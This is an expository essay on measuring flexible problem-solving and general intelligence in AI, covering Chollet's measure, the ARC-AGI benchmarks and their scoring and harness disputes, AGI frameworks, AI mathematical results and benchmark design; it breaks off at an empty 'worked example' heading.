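Riddles with the trick removed test whether a solver can drop a familiar method. Some other problems have no familiar method, so the solver must develop one while working. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC benchmarks, which grew out of a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In that paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or more training data. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

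intelligence = average over tasks of [V × GD / (P + E)]

- V is the value of reaching a set level of skill at the task.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the task goes beyond the training examples. It is 0 if the simplest rule that fits the examples is already enough.
- P stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system had before it met the task.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system takes in while learning.

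The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system could have. Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task with V = 1 and GD = 0.6, so a test of skill alone would rate them equally. The first has P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, so its value for this task is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second knew more at the start and needed more experience, with P = 0.5 and E = 0.3, so its value is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

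Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them through the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that program. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) applies the idea more simply, by keeping P and E small. According to *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, the tasks need only "core knowledge" that people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves.

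### A grid puzzle

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to produce the output for a new input. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the input is 3 × 3 and the output is 9 × 9. Here # is a coloured cell and a dot is an empty one.

```
Input      Output

# . #      # . #  . . .  # . #
# . #      # . #  . . .  # . #
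# # .      # # .  . . .  # # .

           # . #  . . .  # . #
           # . #  . . .  # . #
           # # .  . . .  # # .

           # . #  # . #  . . .
           # . #  # . #  . . .
           # # .  # # .  . . .
```

The rule is to replace each coloured cell with a small copy of the whole input. A solver might first guess that the output is an enlarged input, with each coloured cell becoming a solid 3 × 3 block, but that would fill 6 × 9 = 54 cells and the output has only 36.

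A person may find this rule by spotting the input's shape inside the output. A program can instead try combinations of operations, such as copying and enlarging, until one fits every example. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the third version, describes the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, as a brute-force search of this kind. That program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In 2024 the best result was 53.5%, from a method that keeps training the model during the test.

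ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires longer reasoning than the first version. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, up from 30 seconds. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

How these results compare with people's depends on which human figure one uses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists people at 100%, but this means only that at least two testers solved each puzzle. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the figure should be about 53%. By that figure, the 2025 winner was well behind people and the 2026 winner is well ahead.

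Different methods can also solve different puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that looks for short rules without using a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, more than either had scored separately, although the sets of puzzles were not the same. A combination like this has a larger repertoire, but if it runs both methods on every puzzle, it isn't selecting a strategy.

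### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. On each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player learned earlier.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out which part of the picture moves when they press a key, what blocks it and where it has to go. Once there are guards, the player must also learn how fights work. Patrols make the game harder still because a path that is clear now may be blocked two turns later.

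To make each game new, the designers tested whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If the separate programs totaled 400 lines, for example, a shared program of 200 lines would mean the games were too similar. They also wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed the first level to be easier.

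### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the human baseline. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, ARC Prize sets h to the median number of actions among the players who finished that level. If an even number finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

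Suppose four people finish a level in 18, 22, 26 and 35 actions. The baseline is the third player's 26. A system that takes 40 actions scores (26/40)², or about 42%.

The same system would have scored only 30% under the original rule, which used the second-best player. ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the rule changed because one lucky run should not set the standard for everyone.

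A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score more than 100% on a level. With 24 actions against a baseline of 26, the formula gives (26/24)² = 117%, which the paper's text caps at 115%. The equation printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, so it would allow scores up to 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add to 21, so a system that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/21, or 48%. The final score is the average over all games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so a level finished at that limit earns (1/5)² = 4%.

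Only moves in the game count as actions. Trial and error in the game therefore lowers a system's score, but reasoning at length or searching exhaustively in its own simulation of the game does not.

In a forum post, momom2 objects that the rule is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a player matches the best people, because squaring heavily penalizes slower players and the cap limits the credit for much faster ones. Models have since received many different scores between 0% and 100%, so the rule does distinguish between them. The objection to the human score of 100% is stronger, because a game qualifies if just two of its ten testers finish it, and OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

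### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, one had scored 100%.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
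| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores up to September are for ARC Prize's 55 unpublished "semi-private" games, which are harder than its 25 public ones. The last three rows are Faisal's figures. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a score of 79% for Fable 5.2.

In September, with OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. However, the model's run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

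Much smaller systems have also done well. ARC Prize runs a competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won its 2026 ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%. A year earlier, the winner of a preview competition had scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by learning which actions change the picture and trying many of them.

### The dispute over the harness

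OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objects to the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record holds only about 42 pictures, and some games take hundreds of moves.

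OpenAI turned on two settings. One retains the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and neither contains any information about the games.

ARC Prize wants to measure models without help designed for the test, because it worries that a harness can contain solutions its designers found. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a check in which researchers built harnesses while looking at only three games and then tried them on others. Claude Opus 4.6 with one of these harnesses rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without provider-specific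 settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions.

The experiment with the three games is a good argument against harnesses that include strategies for the games, but a weak one against OpenAI's settings, which are just as useful for writing software. The people who set the baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so deleting the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that they didn't have.

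But ARC Prize is right that the settings make models harder to compare. Gemini 4 Argon scores 31 points below Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, yet gets a nearly perfect score with Google's settings. The standard harness may partly measure how well a model writes notes for itself, which is useful but a different skill from working out a game's rules.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but people still mix them up. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a very large improvement for two months. The model therefore accounts for much more of the progress than Constantin's title suggests.

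Constantin also noticed that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from how the settings handle the rest of the record. On the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness does keep.

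### Which strategies worked

Early models failed in ways that resemble mental set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of two models that scored under 1%. The models sometimes gave up a correct hypothesis and sometimes got stuck on a wrong one.

More successful systems turn the picture into symbols. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and carried it forward in its notes. In a game with mechanisms that grow, shrink and turn, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. It also noted which cell to click to rotate something. With such notes, a model doesn't have to interpret 4,096 cells from scratch before every move.

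A model can write the rules of a game as a program if its harness lets it run code. In the maze game with guards, Astra began with a script for finding paths. It added a second for combat and a third for the patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness around this idea in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests it against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system scored 99% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, so the total is higher than a single run would give.

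Short experiments help expose errors in such a program. The agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) must state a prediction with each batch of moves, so every batch tests its current idea of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in this harness, compared with 13.3% in the official one. The instructions specific to this method took only 50 lines, while an earlier system by the same group used six specialised agents and thousands of lines of code. A complicated harness is evidently not necessary. ARC Prize noted that one prize-winning entry in the first round of the 2026 competition got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

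*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that combines these methods with an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card. For ARC-AGI-3, the system tests hypotheses with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, so they remain available after the model's context fills up and restarts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. This approach scored 87.22%. Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

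A list of ruled-out hypotheses directly addresses the early models' habit of sticking to a wrong idea. It helps the system switch after a failure, which is one part of flexibility. But the agents follow much the same procedure in every game: guess the rules, test them, write them down and plan. Like the General Problem Solver's means-ends analysis, this is one general method for many problems. The scores don't show whether an agent has several ways to explore a game or picks the one that suits the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) identifies unreliability at exploring and comparing alternatives as the weak point of an agent from May, though the agent could build useful models of a game.

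### Whether a right answer rests on the right rule

A solver can produce the right grid from the wrong rule. Suppose the intended rule of a puzzle is to keep only the largest object, and the largest object is red in every example. "Keep the red object" fits the examples equally well, and it gives the right answer if the largest object in the test is also red.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues tested models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles built around basic concepts such as inside and outside. Models had to give both the output grid and the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept. When the grids were given as text, the best models produced about as many right answers as people. But their rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended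 concept much less often than people's rules did.

When the models saw the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, although many of their rules still captured the intended concept. In those cases, the models found the concept but failed to apply it to the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images. The stated rules are imperfect evidence too, since a model's explanation may differ from what it did, but this would have to affect models much more than people to explain the whole difference between them.

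Later evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where replays show a model's reasoning as well as its moves. ARC Prize reviewed replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Wrong rules led to low scores here, unlike in ConceptARC, probably because a game gives a wrong rule many more chances to fail. Astra's script, which compares predictions with the screen, can expose a wrong rule before the model loses a level. However, it can check a rule only against situations the model has already met, so a rule that has passed every check may still be wrong on the next level.

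A right answer may also come from a routine that the model learned in training. ARC Prize saw a sign of this when testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt showed the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's code for those numbers. The foundation suspects that developers' models have been trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not, so it deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. A developer could still generate thousands of new games and train a model on them, and a high score would not show how much of the model's method came from that training.

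## Whether flexibility is evidence of general intelligence

Training on many similar tasks could also raise a model's score on a test of flexibility without making it better at anything else. A high score therefore counts as progress toward AGI only if there is a reason to connect flexibility with generality. The argument for a connection has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system must solve problems that nobody foresaw when building it.
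2. No single method solves all of these problems.
3. The system therefore needs several methods and a way to choose among them.
4. Measured flexibility is therefore evidence of general intelligence.

### Unforeseen problems

Some definitions of AGI include the ability to solve unforeseen problems. Burnell and colleagues cite an early definition, from the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, that requires a system to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created.

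One could object that developers can foresee nearly every problem that matters. Most working days consist of familiar problems, so a system trained on enough examples of every job might do almost all human work without encountering anything new.

But familiar circumstances can combine in unfamiliar ways. If 50 circumstances can affect a person's taxes, there are 19,600 possible combinations of three, and no set of examples is likely to cover them all. This is a fairly weak kind of novelty, though, because a new combination of familiar parts may need only familiar methods.

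### Whether one method could be enough

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems of a given size. This result is sometimes used to argue that no single method is enough, but it doesn't show that for real problems, because the average counts every possible problem equally and real problems have regularities. Something similar is true of prediction. Suppose one rule predicts that the second of two digits will match the first, and another predicts that it won't. Over the four sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11, each rule is right twice. But if digits usually repeat, the first rule is better and a solver may never need the other.

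In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that works on every problem whose solutions a program can find and check. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, until one of them produces a solution that passes the check. A program 100 bits long gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the running time, so if that program needs a microsecond, the search could take about three million times the age of the universe. A single method can therefore be enough for a solver with unlimited time, but this one is too slow for any real solver to use.

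A more practical objection to the claim that no single method is enough is that agents playing ARC-AGI-3 use the same guess-and-test method in every game. But an agent using that method must still work out what to guess, and GPT-6 Astra needed different scripts for finding paths and for combat. The claim is therefore most convincing for methods specific enough to determine an agent's next step.

### Whether a solver has to choose

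A solver with many methods could try them all, as GPT-5.5 did when it called several groups of tools at once in Ye's scheduling test. If 20 methods take an hour each and only one works, trying them in random order takes 10.5 hours on average, while picking the right one first takes one hour. A computer can often spend the extra hours or run the methods in parallel, so choosing well may matter less for machines than for people.

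Trying everything also works only when success can be recognised and mistakes can be undone. A surgeon can't try 20 operations on the same patient. Someone deciding how to respond to a distant friend may never find out whether another response would have been better. A system that handles only problems where it can easily retry and reliably check the result would therefore fall short of most definitions of AGI.

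### What passing a test would show

A flexible system need not be general, even if every general system is flexible. A model could learn five ways to solve water-jar problems, choose perfectly among them, and still be unable to plan a journey. So passing a test of flexibility can be evidence of generality but not proof, and the evidence is weaker if a narrow system could easily pass.

Suppose researchers give a system a 10% chance of being general before the test, and a general system would pass 90% of the time.

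| Chance that a narrow system passes | Chance the system is general if it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% |

In the last row, passing hardly changes the estimate. Training a model on similar tasks makes a test more like the one in that row, because such training helps narrow systems pass.

Psychologists can draw broad conclusions from a few tests because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern may not hold for AI systems, because developers can train them heavily on one kind of task and hardly at all on another.

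### Google DeepMind's framework

One response is to test many abilities separately. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind make problem solving one of their ten faculties and divide it into five steps. In the Game of 24 with 4, 4, 6 and 8, a player might go through them like this:

- represent the problem: each number must appear exactly once
- find relevant knowledge: 24 = 4 × 6
- set subgoals: make 6 from 4, 6 and 8
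- plan: subtract 6 from 8, then add 4
- carry out the plan: do the arithmetic

Burnell and colleagues cover switching to another method after a failure, along with other parts of flexibility, separately from the five steps.

| Part of flexibility | Where it appears in the framework |
|---|---|
| Knowing which strategies are effective | Problem solving |
| Switching between tasks or ways of thinking | Executive functions, as "cognitive flexibility" |
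| Suppressing a habitual response | Executive functions, as "inhibitory control" |
| Changing strategy to correct an error | Metacognition |
| The strategies a system typically uses | Propensities, outside the ten faculties |

The framework therefore gives no single score for flexibility. It also scores results rather than methods, but results can still reveal flexibility if the tasks are well chosen. One such task is Luchins's 28, 76, 3 problem, which the long method can't solve.

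Burnell and colleagues propose testing in three stages. Researchers first give the system private tasks that target particular abilities, in various formats and levels of difficulty, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they work out what share of these people the system outperforms on each ability.

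The result is a profile with a score for each faculty rather than an average, which could hide a weakness. For example, a system that beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on the tenth would average 91%. Burnell and colleagues would conclude from the low score that the system doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would do so. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in 11 would. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better all-round profile than most people.

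### A score based on human mental tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes a single score based on ten areas of ability, each worth 10% of the total and tested with adapted versions of tests designed for people. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities largely by which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

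GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models did much better in areas that depend on knowledge than in some basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories. The scores are a useful record of progress up to 2025, but both models are far behind the best models of late 2026.

A score of 57% doesn't mean that a system is 57% of the way to AGI. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth, long-term memory, would score 90% but couldn't learn a new job over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues also report the uneven scores across areas, which are more informative than the total.

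Human tests may not measure the same abilities in models as in people. A vocabulary test can help predict how well a person reasons, partly because people who pick up words easily often reason well too. A model can learn the words from an enormous amount of text, so its vocabulary score may be much weaker evidence of its reasoning.

### Whether the method matters if the results are right

Burnell and colleagues cite the neuroscientist David Marr to support measuring what a system accomplishes rather than how it does so. In a 1982 book, Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

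A child and a Claude model can both add 36 and 59, but they use different procedures and run on different hardware. The child carries the one, while the model combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, and a brain works differently from a computer chip. Flexibility, in the sense of having several strategies and choosing among them, is about procedures. A framework that covers only what a system computes therefore leaves out part of flexibility.

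*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the best-known argument that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the procedure that produces it. Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have stored all the sensible conversations that fit within a set time. Whatever the person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own.

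One objection to Block's argument is that nobody could build the machine. If a person can make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine needs replies for about 10⁶⁰ conversations, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable. If it would behave intelligently without being intelligent, then intelligent behaviour is not the same thing as intelligence.

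Block's argument works against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. It is less of a problem for using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because the size of a look-up table limits what it can explain. With card values from 1 to 13, the Game of 24 has only 1,820 different hands, so a small table is enough for perfect play. But no table could cover all possible conversations or contain an answer that nobody knew when the table was made. Success on a wide range of new problems is therefore good evidence against pure look-up, although it doesn't show how many other methods a system has.

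A method can be general without resembling a human one. If a model's way of adding gives the right sum wherever a child's does, the two methods are equally general. Requiring human-like procedures would make similarity to people part of the definition of AGI, but that similarity is separate from how many problems a system can solve.

The method still matters for predicting what a system will do on problems outside the test. In the Game of 24, the solver who recalled an answer did as well as the one who searched, but not after one number was changed. Researchers can test a system on only a sample of the problems it will meet, so knowing its method helps them judge whether its success will extend to the rest. If they could test it on all of them, they would know how general it is without knowing its method.

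### What AI's mathematical results show

Long-standing open problems in mathematics are a good test of these views because no model can have memorised an answer that nobody had found. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

When OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October, only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). This suggests that AI does not mostly search for counterexamples, which can require less understanding than a general proof. A famous counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map made from polynomials can be undone near every point, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. *A digestion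 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) states and analyses this case.

OpenAI's release is also the best evidence of what a single model can do. Leech and colleagues report that an average result took very roughly as much computing as an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription uses in three hours. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt. The results therefore don't seem to depend on thousands of agents each trying a different approach, although one agent can try several in three hours.

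A proof shows more of the strategy behind it than a numerical answer does, because a proof must include the decisive step. Mathematicians' early readings of proofs suggest that these steps vary a great deal.

Some proofs use strategies that people had already outlined. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described how Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant AI input, extended an existing approach to show that fluids can develop infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify them. In November, the two proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof uses a different strategy, also among those experts expected,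 which is to build an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

Other proofs take an idea from one subject and use it in another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. People often fail to notice that an old solution fits a new problem, as most of Gick and Holyoak's students did, so a model's ability to apply a known trick to such different problems is notable.

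Avoiding a familiar approach can also be the decisive step in a proof. One of OpenAI's papers addresses whether an algorithm could determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians were stuck because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

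A fourth proof looks stranger to people. It establishes the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The model invented a code, a redundant way of representing information, that resembled neither of two familiar ones. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, as calling the code "some alien craziness". But the proof has passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so an unfamiliar method can evidently succeed where specialists' methods had not.

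These cases are good evidence that OpenAI's model can use a wide range of mathematical methods, but they show much less about how it chooses among them. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten. For most of the rest, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model picked a suitable method early, switched after failures, or kept trying one method on the problems it failed to solve. The mathematician Henry Wilton also complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how it selected the problems.

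Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems the same harness and $300 per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Astra is not the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October results, and later models may do better. Still, because Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems in advance, their test gives a success rate, which a list of announced successes can't provide.

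Even a fixed list doesn't show how new the methods are. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a solution already in the literature to combining known techniques in ways that count as research. It can be hard to judge where a proof falls in this range, particularly if people can't follow it. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, made with an internal Claude model, exists only as a very large piece of Lean code. Tao reports, from a very early analysis, that it seems to draw on the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with other fields.

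Some scholars argue that such a proof is not yet a full solution. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics aims at understanding, not just answers. This is a good reason for mathematicians to care about methods, but it concerns a proof's value to people, and a system could solve a very wide range of problems while explaining all its solutions badly.

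Mathematics is also only a small part of what Burnell and colleagues would test. They list it as one of five kinds of problem solving, which is itself one of ten faculties. Lean can check a finished proof mechanically, so a system can discard failed attempts with little effort. An architect can't check the design of a house this way, and may learn that it was wrong only after people have moved in.

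## How to build a benchmark of flexible problem-solving

To measure how well a solver chooses its methods, a benchmark's designers need to know which methods could solve each problem and how well each one works for that solver. Solving a problem, even one as hard as an open conjecture, doesn't show whether the solver chose a good method or just had time to try many.

### Deciding what the score should mean

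A test has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers, published up to 2024, that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

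"Flexibility" can also be defined in several ways. One designer might count the strategies a model can list, while another might test whether it follows a new rule. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the ability, state what they leave out and measure its components separately. The components of flexibility, as defined here, are repertoire, strategy selection and switching after a failure. Designers should also measure how well the solver carries out each strategy, because an arithmetic slip could otherwise look like a bad choice of strategy.

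Difficulties unrelated to problem-solving can also distort a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, and a model that picks the right method can still lose marks for a misplaced bracket.

### Choosing the problems

Many of the problems should have at least two strategies that work, so that the solver has a choice. For example, a problem could ask for the average speed of a car that drives for two hours at 40 km/h and then for two hours at 60 km/h. The algebraic method is to divide the total distance by the total time, which gives 200 / 4 = 50 km/h. A shortcut is to average the two speeds, which also gives 50 km/h.

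Each such problem needs a partner that looks similar but for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the car drives 120 km at 40 km/h and another 120 km at 60 km/h, the trip takes five hours, so its average speed is 240 / 5 = 48 km/h, but the shortcut still gives 50. Both versions are necessary. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, the original riddles alone would have made models look much better than people.

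The shortcut should work about as often as it fails, so a solver can't do well by always suspecting a trick. A third version, with a cyclist instead of a car, would show whether rewording alone lowers the score.

Existing exams are a risky source of problems. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Results on such problems may not hold for larger numbers. Convenient numbers may also make shortcuts work unusually often, which would matter even more for a test of strategy selection. Designers can avoid convenient numbers by drawing values at random from a stated range.

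The order of the problems matters because people tend to reuse the strategy they just used. Lemaire and Leclere, in *Strategy Repetition in Young and Older Adults*, asked people to estimate products such as 47 × 86 by rounding both numbers down (40 × 80 = 3,200) or both up (50 × 90 = 4,500). The exact answer is 4,042, so rounding up is better, but rounding down is better for 43 × 78, which is 3,354. People used the same strategy on consecutive problems more often than chance would predict. A test should therefore give each person a different random order, and give a model each problem in a new conversation. The exception is a test of mental set, where earlier problems are meant to influence later ones.

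Keeping the problems private guards against contamination. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* uses 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI also keeps the game secret, so developers can't easily prepare for it. But outsiders can't judge what such a test measures. Benchmark designers could publish a few sample problems and let an independent auditor see the rest.

Finally, written questions may not be enough. *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) reports that interactive games distinguished models better than standard benchmarks, and that scores on tests of executive functions were more closely related to results in games than to results on those benchmarks. The rules of a game can also change halfway through, so games are well suited to testing switching.

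### Measuring strategies with and without a choice

Watching which strategies people choose is a poor way to find out how good those strategies are. Suppose a child has these success rates in multiplication:

| Method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the answer | 95% | 50% |
| Repeated addition | 90% | 80% |

If the child used a single strategy on equal numbers of easy and hard problems, recall would succeed 72.5% of the time and addition 85%. But the child sensibly recalls the easy answers and adds on the hard problems, so an observer sees recall succeed 95% of the time and addition 80%, and might conclude that the child should recall more often.

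The choice/no-choice method avoids this bias. Siegler and Lemaire (1997) demonstrated it in three experiments in *Older and younger adults strategy choices in multiplication*. The experimenter assigns a different strategy to each no-choice condition, and people must use it on every problem. This shows how fast and accurate each strategy is on each kind of problem. In the choice condition, people choose their own strategies, and the researcher compares their choices with what would have worked best for them.

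Two groups can use each strategy equally often but differ in how well they match strategies to problems. *Adults' age-related differences in adaptivity of strategy choices* describes four experiments in which people estimated the answers to multiplication problems. Younger and older adults preferred similar strategies overall, but the older adults less often chose the one that suited the problem.

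The choice condition should come first, since telling people to use a strategy may teach them one they wouldn't have considered. People also need different but equally hard problems in each condition. In *Assessing age-related patterns in strategy selection on a mathematical problem-solving task*, people repeatedly solved the same four multiplication problems, and most eventually recalled the answers instead of calculating. A model can start each condition with no memory of the others, so researchers can give it the same problems every time.

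### A worked example

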